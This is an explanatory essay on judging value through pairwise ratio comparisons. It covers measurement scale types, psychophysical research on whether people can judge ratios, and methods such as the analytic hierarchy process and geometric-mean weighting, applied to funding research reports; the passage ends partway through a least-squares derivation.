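# Judging value by pairwise ratios instead of absolute scores

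## What does it mean to judge value by ratio?

A ratio judgment is a kind of pairwise comparison in which someone estimates how many times as valuable one item is as another. The main alternative is an absolute score, a number that someone gives to one item alone, such as 7 out of 10 or an amount in a fixed unit like dollars. By the 1930s psychologists were asking ratio questions about the loudness of tones. Managers make ratio judgments in the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used procedure for setting priorities when several criteria compete. More recently, people who evaluate research and fund open-source software have tried ratio judgments because they must put numbers on things that have no market price and no obvious unit.

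### Four questions about three reports

Suppose a foundation wants to split $90,000 among three finished research reports, A, B and C, in proportion to their value. A committee member could answer four kinds of question about them.

The most familiar method asks for an absolute score. The member reads each report alone and writes down 8, 6 and 5 out of 10. This is simple, and a fourth report can be added later without rescoring the first three. But a point has no fixed value. The step from 5 to 6 may be smaller than the step from 7 to 8, a colleague may give an 8 to a report this member would give a 6, and the maximum of 10 limits how much higher a great report can score than a decent one. A fixed unit would solve most of these problems if research had one. In *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, Sempere (2021) considers an "adjusted research paper" as the unit and warns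 that this approach can get messy.

The member could instead rank the reports from best to worst as A, B, C. But the ranking would be the same whether C were nearly as good as B or a thousand times worse, so it gives no way to divide the money.

A binary choice requires even less, only a judgment of which of two reports is better. *Polling Rank* (Kessler, Alkire and Kane, 2026) describes software that collects participants' pairwise comparisons of text items and turns them into a ranking. A single choice is quick to make but doesn't show how much better one item is than the other.

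Ratio judgments restore the information about how far apart the reports are in value. If the member thinks A is 3 times as valuable as B, and B twice as valuable as C, the three values are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, and the authors get $60,000, $20,000 and $10,000. The ratios don't show whether the reports deserve $90,000 between them, since three brilliant reports and three nearly worthless ones could have the same ratios.

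For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers in effective altruism (EA, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) each spent an hour or two comparing the value of 15 very different documents. One of them, Gavin Leech, rated the book *Superintelligence* as 100 times as valuable as the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, according to *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, which reanalyses the data. Sempere explains that someone who rates Claude Shannon's paper *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* as 50 times as valuable as the book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* should be indifferent between one paper as fundamental as Shannon's and about 50 books as valuable as *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

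### Why "three times" needs a zero

Whether "3 times as valuable" means anything depends on the scale used to measure value. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). It sorts them by the changes one can make to all the numbers at once without losing what they represent. The fewer changes a scale permits, the more its numbers mean. The table applies three of the scale types to the reports, starting from values of 6, 2 and 1.

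| Scale | Permitted change to every value v | 6, 2, 1 may become | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing transformation | 36, 4, 1 | the order |
| Interval | v to av + b, with a above zero | 15, 7, 5 | the order, and ratios of differences: the gap from B to A is still 4 times the gap from C to B |
| Ratio | v to av, with a above zero | 12, 4, 2 | all of that, and the ratios themselves: A is still 3 times B |

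Dividing the foundation's money in proportion to value makes sense only if the committee's values are on a ratio scale. If they have only interval meaning, then 15, 7 and 5 are as correct as 6, 2 and 1, but A's author would get $50,000 under the first set and $60,000 under the second.

Temperature is the usual example. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the Celsius reading, but *Does "Better Than" Have a Common Scale?* (Rast, 2024) points out that the same rise takes a Fahrenheit thermometer from 50 to 68. The ratios differ because each scale sets its zero by convention, at a different temperature. Ratios between differences are the same on both scales, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 15 on either thermometer. Ratios of temperatures are meaningful on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, and there the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius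 is an increase of about 3.5%.

The best-known theory of how to measure value puts it on the weaker kind of scale. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numbers, called utilities, from a person's choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. Setting Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5 represents the same choices equally well, and Bangkok is then 4. Cardiff is 1.33 times Bangkok on the first set of numbers and 1.25 times on the second, so the person's choices don't determine how many times as good Cardiff is. They do determine how improvements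 compare, because the improvement from Amsterdam to Cardiff is 4/3 of the improvement from Amsterdam to Bangkok whichever numbers one uses.

Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, takes this as a general truth about preference. Following the measurement theorist Jonathan Barzilai, Wolfert holds that preference scores have no absolute zero, that even a 0-to-100 rating is an interval scale in disguise, and that the only quantity with a fixed meaning is a ratio of two differences:

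k = (p_a − p_b) / (p_c − p_d)

Ratio judgments can still be meaningful if one option has a privileged claim to be the zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, we can then compare ratios of distances from that option. In the holiday case, it might be staying at home. If home is at 1/2 on the first set of numbers, Cardiff is 1/2 above it and Bangkok 1/4 above it, so Cardiff is twice as good a holiday as Bangkok. On the second set, home is at 3, Cardiff is 2 above it and Bangkok 1 above it, so Cardiff is again twice as good.

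For research the natural zero is the world in which the project never happened. Write v(A) for the value of the world with report A and v(0) for the value of the world without any of the reports. "A is 3 times as valuable as B" then means

(v(A) − v(0)) / (v(B) − v(0)) = 3

which is Wolfert's k with the same baseline in both differences. So a ratio of values is a ratio of improvements over a common starting point, and it is as respectable as the starting point is clear. Ratios of improvements in general need no such agreement. A member who thinks that replacing C with B would be a quarter as useful as replacing B with A can hold that view with no opinion about the zero at all.

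In practice, the zero point can be unclear. If another team would have published A's main finding a year later, A's value is that of having the finding a year earlier. A committee member who takes this into account will give a much lower ratio than one who assumes nobody else would ever have made the finding, even if they agree on everything about the report itself. *Relative value functions*, an essay from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds estimation tools, therefore lists clear counterfactuals among the method's requirements. According to the essay, one can estimate the value of electing one presidential candidate over another, but not the value of a candidate in isolation.

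Possible harm also complicates ratios. Sempere's tool assumes that all research is net-positive, and most ratio questions rely on a similar assumption. A ratio scale can include negative values, as Rast observes of wealth and debt, but a ratio alone doesn't show whether two values are both positive or both negative. In an example from *Relative value functions*, two people agree on the ratio between two projects to develop clean meat, a substitute for meat from farmed animals, but one believes that both projects do good and the other believes that both do net harm because of their effects on insects. And if a project might be worth roughly nothing, dividing by its value produces ratios that approach infinity.

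Some comparisons may have no ratio, with or without a zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that some philosophers reserve the word "incommensurable" for things that people can rank but cannot place on any scale of amounts. It seems sensible to conclude, as Rast does, that "better than" has no single scale type, and that the type depends on the way in which one thing is better. A report that saves lives has a countable benefit with an obvious zero, but it is much less clear that a "more insightful" report does.

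### Multiplicative consistency

Ratio judgments can contradict one another in a way that a single ranking cannot. If A is 3 times as valuable as B and B is 2 times as valuable as C, then A must be 6 times as valuable as C. Ratio judgments are coherent if they have multiplicative consistency, which means that for any three items A, B and C on the list, the A-to-B ratio times the B-to-C ratio equals the A-to-C ratio.

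In *Do Inconsistency Indices Measure Inconsistency of Preferences?*, Brunelli and Corrente (2025) give an equivalent condition, that a set of answers is consistent exactly when a single list of positive values reproduces every ratio in it. Setting one item's value to 1 and giving every other item its ratio to that item produces the list. With C set to 1, B is 2 and A is 6, so the A-to-B ratio must be 6/2 if the answers are consistent.

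Logarithms make this easier because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 10, the logarithm of 3 is about 0.48, that of 2 about 0.30, and that of 6 about 0.78, which is their sum. A factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, has a logarithm of 1. "Three times as valuable" and "a third as valuable" become +0.48 and −0.48, equal steps in opposite directions. Each report then has a position on a line, a ratio judgment estimates the distance between two positions, and judgments are consistent when the distances add up. Choosing a different reference item shifts every position by the same amount. Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales, and that restriction matters here too, because an item worth zero or less has no position on the line.

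Real answers are rarely consistent with each other. In one of Sempere's trials, item 1 came out at about 50 times the value of item 0, and item 2 at 100 times the value of item 1. Those ratios imply that item 2 is worth 5,000 times as much as item 0, but the direct answer was about 1,000. On the logarithmic line, the two steps add up to 3.7 and the direct distance is 3.0, a discrepancy of 0.7 of an order of magnitude. Brunelli and Corrente treat such inconsistency as the normal case, in which an analyst has to settle for the list of values whose ratios come closest to the answers.

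### Three separate claims

Advocates of ratio questions tend to run three claims together. They are independent, and each could be true while the others fail.

One reason to ask for ratios is that they are easier for people to give. *Relative value functions* says this is the main reason the institute's earlier experiments used them. A judge with some reasonable idea of value can start comparing projects without a unit. One worry is that few people have practice at this. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of collecting jurors' ratios to fund software for the Ethereum blockchain, reports that jurors had no sense of what a reasonable multiplier looked like.

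Two other claims are that ratios are more coherent and that people agree on them more. These claims are separate, since a judge can be consistent and still disagree with everyone. *Relative value functions* argues that people may agree more on ratios because disputes are often about whole fields. Two people who disagree about whether climate work matters more than work on nuclear risk may still give similar ratios for two climate projects. This is plausible for closely related projects, but less so for a mixed list. The six researchers varied widely in their answers about 15 very different documents, and individual researchers also gave different answers when they saw similar comparisons in a different form.

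The last claim is that ratios preserve correlations between uncertain estimates. Someone who has little idea what either of two projects is worth can still record that one is worth about five times the other. This claim is about what a table of ratios can store, so it would hold even if people found the questions hard and answered them inconsistently.

Coherence is the easiest of these properties to check, but it does not establish accuracy, because the analyst's choice of questions can guarantee it. Fifteen documents make 105 pairs, but 14 well-chosen ratios are enough to fix every value, so a judge who answers only those 14 cannot be inconsistent. *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (2025) uses a reduced set of comparisons and advertises consistency "by design". Absolute scores are also coherent automatically. For scores of 8, 6 and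 5, 8/6 times 6/5 is 8/5. Sempere argues for asking about many pairs, instead of comparing everything with one reference item, because the extra questions reveal contradictions that the judge can then reconsider.

A judge can also pass every check and be badly wrong. Calvo and Mazurek (2026), in *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*, study what happens when someone raises every ratio to the same power. Squaring the committee member's answers turns 3, 2 and 6 into 9, 4 and 36. The order of the reports is unchanged, and the new answers are as coherent as the old ones because 9 times 4 is 36. But A's author now gets about $79,000 of the $90,000. The answers alone can't show whether the member meant 3 or 9. The Ethereum jurors seemed to lean towards large multipliers, and one rated the programming language Solidity at 999 times the value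 of Remix, another project on the list. After the organisers reconciled that answer with all the others, Solidity stood to receive roughly a quarter of the money.

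## Can people judge ratios at all?

The Ethereum juror who answered 999 may have had no ratio in mind, only a strong feeling that Solidity mattered far more than Remix. Psychologists have studied this possibility for decades, mostly with tones and lights. An experimenter can set a tone to an exact level, play it again on another day, and check whether a listener who reaches "six times as loud" in two different ways chooses the same level both times.

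### Stevens's methods

From the 1950s, S. S. Stevens promoted procedures in which people directly report the ratios between their sensations. In the best known, magnitude estimation, the experimenter shows a light as the standard and calls its brightness 10. The observer then gives every later light a number in proportion, such as 20 if it looks twice as bright or 5 if it looks half as bright. Each answer is therefore a ratio judgment against the standard. In a looser version without a standard, observers pick any number for the first light and try to keep later numbers in proportion to it, which is closer to giving absolute scores.

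In ratio production, the experimenter instead names the ratio, and the listener adjusts a tone until it seems, say, three times as loud as the standard. Cross-modality matching uses no numbers. The observer adjusts a light, for example, until it seems as bright as a tone is loud.

From data like these Stevens concluded that sensation follows a power law,

ψ = k·Iᵃ

where I is the physical intensity of the stimulus, ψ is the strength of the sensation, k is a constant that depends on the units, and the exponent a differs from sense to sense. For brightness, Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, cite exponents of .26 to .33 from Stevens's work, so doubling the light makes it look only about a quarter brighter. The exponent for the length of a line is about 1, and a line of twice the length looks twice as long. For electric shock it is about 3.5, which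 means that doubling the current makes the shock feel 11 times as strong. The exponent for loudness is about .3 when I is the intensity of the sound. A tenfold increase in intensity, which is 10 decibels, then doubles the loudness.

Cross-modality matching gave Stevens a way to check these exponents. If loudness grows with exponent a and brightness with exponent b, the intensity of a light adjusted to match a tone must grow as the tone's intensity to the power a/b. *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness* (Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum, 2021) reports that the few direct tests confirmed this prediction. But the check can miss errors in the exponents. *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1980) recounts an objection that the psychologist Fred Attneave raised in 1962. Suppose that people say "four times" when a sensation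 has only doubled, and "nine times" when it has tripled. Every exponent will come out at double its true value, but a/b will be unchanged and the matches will still fit.

Magnitude estimation doesn't require a physical stimulus, so social scientists adopted it too. In the 1960s the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang used it to scale the seriousness of crimes, and others have used it to scale the prestige of occupations. Most such judgments have no physical intensity I to put into the power law, and the scale depends entirely on people's ability to report ratios.

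### One relation or two?

In 1961 the psychologist Warren Torgerson suggested that people cannot judge ratios. He conjectured that an observer perceives a single relation between two stimuli and describes it as a ratio or a difference, depending on which the experimenter asks for.

Most magnitude estimation experiments could not have revealed this. When observers compare every tone with one standard, the tone with the largest ratio to the standard also has the largest difference from it. Observers should then rank the tones in the same order whether they are told to judge ratios or differences, regardless of the mental operation they use.

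Birnbaum's test varies both members of the pair. Suppose four tones have subjective loudnesses of 1, 3, 4 and 7. The pair 4 and 1 has a ratio of 4 and a difference of 3, while the pair 7 and 3 has a ratio of 2.33 and a difference of 4. Someone who can compute both relations should rank 4-and-1 higher when judging ratios and 7-and-3 higher when judging differences. Someone who only subtracts will rank 7-and-3 higher both times. The test compares only the order of the judgments, so it works even if the observer understands "four times" in an unusual way.

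Birnbaum applied this reasoning to nine experiments. Their subjects had judged the heaviness of weights, the loudness and pitch of tones, the darkness of dot patterns and grey papers, the likeableness of adjectives from "cruel" to "sincere", and how far east or west American cities lie. In all nine, the "ratios" and "differences" were in nearly the same order, as expected if people perform one operation for both tasks.

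Stanley Rule and Dwight Curtis offered a rival explanation, that people can compute both ratios and differences but exaggerate ratios when they put them into numbers, so that "seven times" might stand for a subjective ratio of about 3.8. Birnbaum added the average exaggeration Rule and Curtis had found to the ratio model, and the subtraction model still fitted all nine sets of data better. The ratio model could fit as well only if the exaggeration was so extreme that the two models' predictions became hard to tell apart.

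How can people who subtract produce numbers that look like ratios? In Birnbaum's account they exponentiate the difference. If s_A and s_B are the positions of two items on a subjective scale, the reported ratio is roughly

R = exp(s_A − s_B) = exp(s_A) / exp(s_B)

and the right-hand side is a perfectly good ratio of two positive numbers. Someone who says "twice" for one step along the scale and "four times" for two steps will satisfy multiplicative consistency without ever having judged a ratio. Passing that check is therefore no evidence that the judge's scale has a true zero.

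The instructions may encourage people to judge differences when asked for ratios. Experimenters often explain the task with example answers such as an eighth, a quarter, a half, equal, twice, four times and eight times. An observer who treats these as seven evenly spaced categories will turn equal differences into equal ratios. In the experiment with cities, subjects reported how many times as "easterly" Philadelphia is as San Francisco. Their replies fitted a ratio model well, even though the question has no answer because easterliness has no zero. In Rose and Birnbaum (1975), *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals*, subjects divided a line to show either the ratio or the difference between two numerals, and the two tasks gave nearly identical data.

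Occupational prestige is closer to what a funder has to judge. A textbook chapter, *Psychological Scaling with “Ratios” and “Differences”* (2016), analyses an online study in which people rated a physician as 4.78 times as prestigious as a factory worker on average. A model in which people subtract explained both their ratio and difference judgments much better than a model that took the ratios at face value, with less than half the squared error. The ratio model did equally well only with an exponent of 9.73. That would mean a physician is only 1.18 times as prestigious as a factory worker, and people raise that ratio to nearly the tenth power before answering "about five times". It is far more plausible that they were reporting a difference in prestige.

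But Torgerson's conjecture doesn't always hold. Birnbaum found that people do use a ratio operation when the things they compare are themselves differences. For example, they can judge the ratio of the distance from San Francisco to Denver to the distance from San Francisco to Philadelphia, because a distance has an obvious zero even though a position on the map does not. Veit, in *Can people compare stimulus information by a ratio operation?*, reached the same conclusion, and an earlier experiment had found separate ratio and difference judgments for the lengths of lines. Birnbaum guesses that people can perform both operations and fall back on subtraction when a ratio would be meaningless.

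More recent experiments removed numbers from the task. In *Ratios and differences in perceptual comparison*, subjects saw pairs of stimuli and clicked somewhere along an unmarked bar. Feedback then showed them the correct spot, which depended on either the ratio or the difference between the stimuli. They learned both rules equally well, and the paper concludes that Torgerson's conjecture is false for this task. Morton, Grice and colleagues (2024), in *Non-symbolic estimation of big and small ratios with accurate and noisy feedback*, repeated the exercise with brightnesses and line lengths and again found no gap in accuracy. But responses were biased towards differences. Of the 20 people trained on differences, 13 responded to differences alone, whereas 28 of the 38 trained on ratios responded to a mixture of the two.

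People can learn to respond to ratios, at least when they get 336 trials and a correction after each mistake. Nobody who compares research reports gets such feedback. Birnbaum's results are more relevant to untrained judges who answer in numbers.

### Doubling, then tripling

In 1996, the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens worked out what pattern of answers would justify Stevens's methods. Narens (2006) separates a strong and a weak version of Stevens's claim. In the strong version, a person who makes a tone "three times as loud" has tripled its loudness. In the weak version, the person has multiplied the loudness by some fixed factor, which need not be 3.

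Each version has its own test. Let φ be the loudness of a tone, and let f(p) be the factor that a listener actually applies on hearing the words "p times". A listener who starts from a tone t and makes another tone x "p times as loud" then produces

φ(x) = f(p) · φ(t)

Narens's axiom of commutativity requires that doubling a tone's loudness and then tripling it should give the same level as tripling first and then doubling. If the equation holds, so does commutativity, because f(2) · f(3) = f(3) · f(2) whatever the two factors are. Multiplicativity is a stronger condition. It requires doubling and then tripling to match a single instruction to make the tone six times as loud, or f(2) · f(3) = f(6). This is true when f(2) = 2, f(3) = 3 and f(6) = 6, but false for many other functions.

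Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) were the first to test both axioms on loudness. In a soundproof booth, they and eight students adjusted a tone until it seemed two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as a standard. On some trials the standard was a tone that the same listener had already doubled or tripled in loudness. Each listener started from two levels, usually 40 and 55 decibels, and made every kind of adjustment 15 times.

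The order in which listeners doubled and tripled a tone's loudness hardly mattered. For one typical listener, doubling and then tripling the loudness of a 40-decibel tone led to 86.5 decibels on average, and tripling and then doubling led to 86.9. This property, called commutativity, held in 17 of 19 tests. But when the same listener tried to make the tone six times as loud in one step, the average was only 81.9 decibels. Multiplicativity, which requires the one-step and two-step results to match, failed in 16 of the 17 cases where commutativity held.

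Doubling and tripling loudness in succession overshot "six times" by about 5 decibels on average, which is roughly a factor of 1.4 in loudness if 10 decibels is a doubling. It even overshot "seven times" by 3.5 to 4 decibels. Ellermeier and Faulhammer wondered whether making two adjustments in a row adds up two errors. They had two of the listeners first match the standard and then make the match six times as loud, but multiplicativity still failed.

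In 2005 Karin Zimmer repeated the test with fractions in place of multiples. Listeners turned a tone down until it had a given fraction of a reference tone's loudness. Their adjustments were also orderly in the way the weak version requires, and the fractions in the instructions again could not be taken as true numbers. Ellermeier and Kattner's *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions* (2026) reports much the same pattern in later experiments on brightness, the size of circles, the duration of tones and musical intervals, with commutativity holding for most people and multiplicativity often failing.

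In Narens's theory, commutativity and some technical assumptions together imply that people have a ratio scale of sensation. The apparent conflict with Birnbaum is mostly about words. Ellermeier and colleagues acknowledge that adding fixed amounts is also commutative, since 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2. And by the exponential formula above, moving a fixed distance along one scale is the same as multiplying by a fixed factor on another. The commutativity experiments establish that "twice" and "three times" are stable instructions for a given listener, which is more than a sceptic might have expected, but they don't establish that "three times" means multiplying by exactly 3.

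Multiplicativity would not quite establish that the numbers can be taken at face value either. If a listener applies the square root of every factor, so that f(p) = √p, then f(2) times f(3) still equals f(6). The same is true of any other power, including the squaring that left the committee's ratios coherent. To justify taking the numbers literally, Narens needs further assumptions about how the mind assigns numbers to sensations, and having listeners adjust a dial cannot test those assumptions.

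### Can the distortion be undone?

If number words are stable but misleading, an analyst might find out what each one stands for and translate. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce took this route. Luce and Steingrimsson (2005) asked listeners whether one sound was at least as loud as another, and they set out conditions under which a numerical scale can represent the answers. A loudness scale can therefore rest on simple orderings, with the meaning of the number words left as something to estimate. For factors above 1, Luce proposed a function of the form

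f(p) = exp[ρ · (ln p)^η]

where ρ and η are constants for each person. When η is 1 this is a plain power function and multiplicativity holds. When η is below 1, large number words are too weak. With ρ at 1 and η at 0.8, for example, "twice" multiplies loudness by 2.1 and "three times" by 2.9, which together make 6.2, but "six times" multiplies it by only 4.9. A listener like this would overshoot in just the way that Ellermeier and Faulhammer observed.

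The evidence for this repair is mixed. Zimmer's second experiment tested a particular increasing function for translating the spoken fractions into true ones, but could not establish it for most of the seven listeners. The direction of the distortion also changes from one task to another. Ellermeier and colleagues asked 20 people to make a sound, say, three times as loud as a light was bright, and then to go back from the sound to a light. Commutativity failed in only 7 of 40 tests, not many more than the four expected by chance at the threshold they used. Multiplicativity failed in 17, but this time "six times" tended to be too strong instead of too weak, so an η estimated from loudness alone would have corrected these answers in the wrong direction. Individuals also differed, and for half of the participants the evidence leaned towards multiplicativity both from light to sound and from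 sound to light.

In the newest test, Ellermeier and Kattner had 13 people make the same doublings and triplings both within one sense and across two. Commutativity failed in 2 of 26 tests within a sense and in 9 of 26 across senses. Adjustments that stayed within hearing also ended several decibels higher than those that used a light as an intermediate step. Ellermeier and Kattner suggest that people measure from a different internal reference point when they switch between senses. Comparing a theorem with a vaccine trial, as a funder might, requires a switch at least as large.

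### Habits with numbers

Even someone who perceived ratios perfectly would introduce errors when choosing numbers to express them. For example, people tend to compress the range of whatever they control. When they assign numbers to stimuli (estimation), they keep the numbers too close together, which makes the exponent of the power law too low. When they adjust stimuli to match numbers (production), they keep the stimuli too close together, which makes the exponent too high. Ellermeier and Faulhammer cite an experiment by Stevens in which the exponents from production were sometimes twice those from estimation or more.

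The choice of stimuli also affects the exponent. Mertens and colleagues describe a review that attributed 30% of the variation in published exponents to the range of stimuli, with wider ranges giving smaller exponents. Exponents also tend to be larger when the standard is in the middle of the range than when it is near one end. For loudness, Mertens and colleagues report published exponents from .24 to .85. A hundredfold increase in the physical quantity makes a tone 3 times as loud with the lower exponent and 50 times as loud with the higher one.

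People's answers also depend on the examples in the instructions. In an experiment by Clairice Veit that Birnbaum describes, observers judged the darkness of the same grey papers after seeing different examples of possible answers. The largest average ratio was 5.3 when the largest example was 4 times, and 7.4 when the largest example was 8 times. The funding jurors are probably no less open to suggestion.

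People also favor round numbers, and their answers become less repeatable as ratios get larger. In one set of loudness data, an observer's answers to the same question varied by about 10% for small ratios and about 30% for large ones.

Mertens and colleagues studied another difficulty, which comes from using a single scale for items above and below the standard. If the standard is 10, weaker items must fit between 0 and 10, but stronger items can get any number above 10. A light that looks a tenth as bright gets a 1, only 9 points below the standard, but one that looks ten times as bright should get 100, 90 points above it. People who think in differences will hesitate to give such a high number. To test this, Mertens and colleagues reversed the scale for some trials, so that brighter lights got smaller numbers. On the reversed scale, the 20 participants gave more extreme ratings to the bright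 lights and less extreme ratings to the dark ones.

The remedy was to split the question. Observers first said whether a light was brighter or darker than the standard, and then how much brighter or darker, always with a number above 10. The relation between light and perceived brightness then looked close to a straight line, instead of Stevens's strongly curved power function. This shows that the wording of the question can determine the shape of the scale, though not that the straight line is correct. Value judgments can easily be split the same way, by asking which of two reports is better and then how many times as valuable the better one is.

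### From loudness to value

In these loudness experiments, a meter lets the experimenter check whether two sequences of adjustments ended at the same sound pressure. Neither the meter nor any other instrument can show that one tone is really three times as loud as another. For value, experimenters can't make even the first check, because nobody can adjust a research report until it is twice as valuable and then measure the setting.

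Some of the tests work without a dial. Birnbaum's comparison of orders needs only a list of items and two sets of questions, as the study of occupational prestige shows. A foundation could ask its committee members for the ratios between all pairs of, say, seven projects, and on another day for the differences. If both sets of answers put the pairs in the same order, the members are probably judging differences both times. Their ratios of 6 to 2 to 1 for reports A, B and C could then come from positions about 2.6, 1 and 0 steps along a scale with no true zero. The order of the reports and the relative sizes of the gaps between them would still be valid, but there would be no basis for splitting the $90,000 in proportion to the ratios.

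Ratios can also be checked across sets of three items, and the loudness experiments suggest a more charitable reading of the contradictions this reveals. In Sempere's trial, the judge's direct ratio fell far short of the product of the other two. The judge may have been confused about the items, or may have had a settled view of all three but used large numbers inconsistently, so that "a thousand times" meant the same as "fifty times" and "a hundred times" multiplied together. If inconsistent use of numbers is the cause, large direct ratios should always fall short of the product or always exceed it across many triples, and an analyst could correct for that. Health economists also find that people's ratios fail to multiply correctly, and they face the same choice between the two explanations.

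The findings on distances suggest that people can judge true ratios when they compare two differences, and the improvements that two projects make are differences. A question that describes the world without either project may therefore get closer to a true ratio than one that only asks "how many times as valuable?", although none of these experiments tested this on anything like research. An easier precaution, based on Veit's grey papers, is to show half of the judges examples that stop at 10 times and the other half examples that go up to 1,000 times. A funder can then see how much the answers differ before relying on the multipliers.

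## How are ratio judgments turned into one list of values?

When a judge compares reports A, B and C in all three pairs, two of the ratios are enough to fix the reports' relative values, and an analyst has to reconcile the third with them. The most widely used procedure is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (1977). AHP has one part that turns ratio judgments into a list of weights and another that adds up weights from several criteria. Some of the best-known objections to AHP concern only the adding up, so they don't count against asking for ratios.

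### Saaty's procedure

An AHP analyst starts by splitting a goal into criteria. In an example from *How to make a decision* (Saaty, 1990), a family wants to buy the most satisfying of three houses and names eight criteria: size, transport, neighbourhood, age, yard space, modern facilities, general condition and financing. The family compares the criteria two at a time by importance to the goal, which takes 28 questions. It then compares the houses two at a time on each criterion, which takes another 24.

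In each question the judge says which of the two items is better or more important, and how strongly. The judge can answer in words, which the analyst converts to numbers: "equal" is 1, "moderate" is 3, "strong" is 5, "very strong" is 7 and "extreme" is 9, with even numbers for answers in between. Saaty stopped at 9 partly because the psychologist George Miller had found that people can handle only seven things at once, plus or minus two.

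The answers go into a square table, the reciprocal matrix. If house A is 6 times as good as B on size, the entry for A against B is 6 and the entry for B against A is 1/6. From each matrix the analyst calculates weights that add up to 1. A house's overall value is then a weighted sum,

V(house) = Σ (weight of criterion × weight of house on that criterion)

The family gave financing the largest weight, 0.333, followed by neighbourhood at 0.188 and size at 0.173. House A had the lowest weight on financing, 0.072, but about 0.75 on both size and neighbourhood. Its overall value was 0.396, against 0.341 for B and 0.263 for C, and the family bought it.

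### Three reports by hand

Suppose a committee member judges report A to be 3 times as valuable as B, B to be 2 times as valuable as C, and A to be 4 times as valuable as C. If these judgments were multiplicatively consistent, the last ratio would be 3 × 2 = 6. The simplest way to get weights is to take the geometric mean of each row of the matrix of pairwise ratios, which for three items is the cube root of the product of the row's three entries. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means makes the weights add up to 1.

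| | A | B | C | Product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 2.289 | 0.625 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.874 | 0.238 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.500 | 0.136 |

The fitted ratios are 2.62 for A to B, 1.75 for B to C and 4.58 for A to C, which are consistent because 2.62 times 1.75 is about 4.58. The member's answers of 3 and 2 implied a ratio of 6 for A to C, but the member answered 4, a disagreement by a factor of 1.5. The fit spreads this disagreement evenly by lowering the 3 and the 2 and raising the 4, each by a factor of 1.145, the cube root of 1.5. If the foundation divides its $90,000 in these ratios, the three authors get about $56,250, $21,460 and $12,290.

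Saaty's own method gives the same weights for three items, though not always for more. Each answer provides an estimate of A's weight. A's own weight is 0.625, 3 times B's weight is 0.715, and 4 times C's weight is 0.546. With consistent answers these estimates would all be equal, and their sum would be exactly 3 times A's weight. Here the sum is 1.886, or 3.018 times A's weight. The same calculation for B and for C also gives 3.018 times their weights. Weights with this property are an eigenvector of the matrix, and the common multiplier λ is the eigenvalue:

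Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · wⱼ = λ · wᵢ for every item i

where aᵢⱼ is the answer for item i against item j, and wᵢ is the weight of item i. The mathematician Oskar Perron proved in 1907 that a matrix of positive numbers has a positive eigenvector that goes with its largest eigenvalue. Saaty uses this principal eigenvector as the list of weights. A computer can find it by starting from equal weights, replacing each weight with its sum, rescaling, and repeating. For the three reports, every weight is within 0.001 of its final value after three rounds.

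Saaty proved that the largest eigenvalue equals the number of items, n, when the answers are consistent, and is larger when they are not. This gives a consistency index,

CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

which is 0.0183/2, or about 0.009, for the three reports. To find out what counts as a large value, Saaty filled matrices with random entries from the 1 to 9 scale and averaged their indices. The figures in the 1990 paper imply an average of about 0.58 for three items. The consistency ratio is the judge's index divided by the random average, here about 0.016. Saaty accepts ratios up to about 0.1 and otherwise asks the judge to reconsider.

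The rule is lenient for short lists. If the member's first two answers are 3 and 2, any answer from 3 to 9 for A against C will pass, even though an answer of 3 implies that B and C are equally valuable. Saaty also applies the rule loosely. The family's comparisons of its eight criteria had a consistency ratio of 0.169, and its comparisons of the houses failed the rule on four of the criteria. Saaty still calculated the ranking from those answers.

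Since consistent answers can still be wrong, Saaty tried the method on quantities with known values. In one test, someone compared six cities two at a time by their distance from Philadelphia. Tokyo got a weight of 0.397, but its true share of the total distance was 0.361. The other five weights were within 0.02 of their true shares. Distance is a favourable case because people seem able to judge its ratios. Saaty proved that consistent answers can reflect any fixed power of the true values, and expected the power to be 1 when people judge from knowledge instead of their senses. That expectation is uncertain, because people in the study of occupational prestige seemed to report differences as if they were ratios.

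### Least squares on logarithms

Cindy Williams and Gordon Crawford argued that the geometric mean is the better estimate. In *Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices* (Williams and Crawford, 1980), a RAND Corporation report for the US Air Force, they assume that errors multiply the true ratios. Let xᵢ be the logarithm of item i's value. Each answer then satisfies

ln aᵢⱼ = xᵢ − xⱼ + error

and the best-fitting positions minimise the sum of squared errors over all pairs,

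S = Σ (ln aᵢⱼ − xᵢ + xⱼ)²

Only the distances between positions matter, so one can require the positions to add up to zero. Setting the derivative of S with respect to xₖ to zero gives

Σⱼ (ln aₖⱼ − xₖ + xⱼ) = 0

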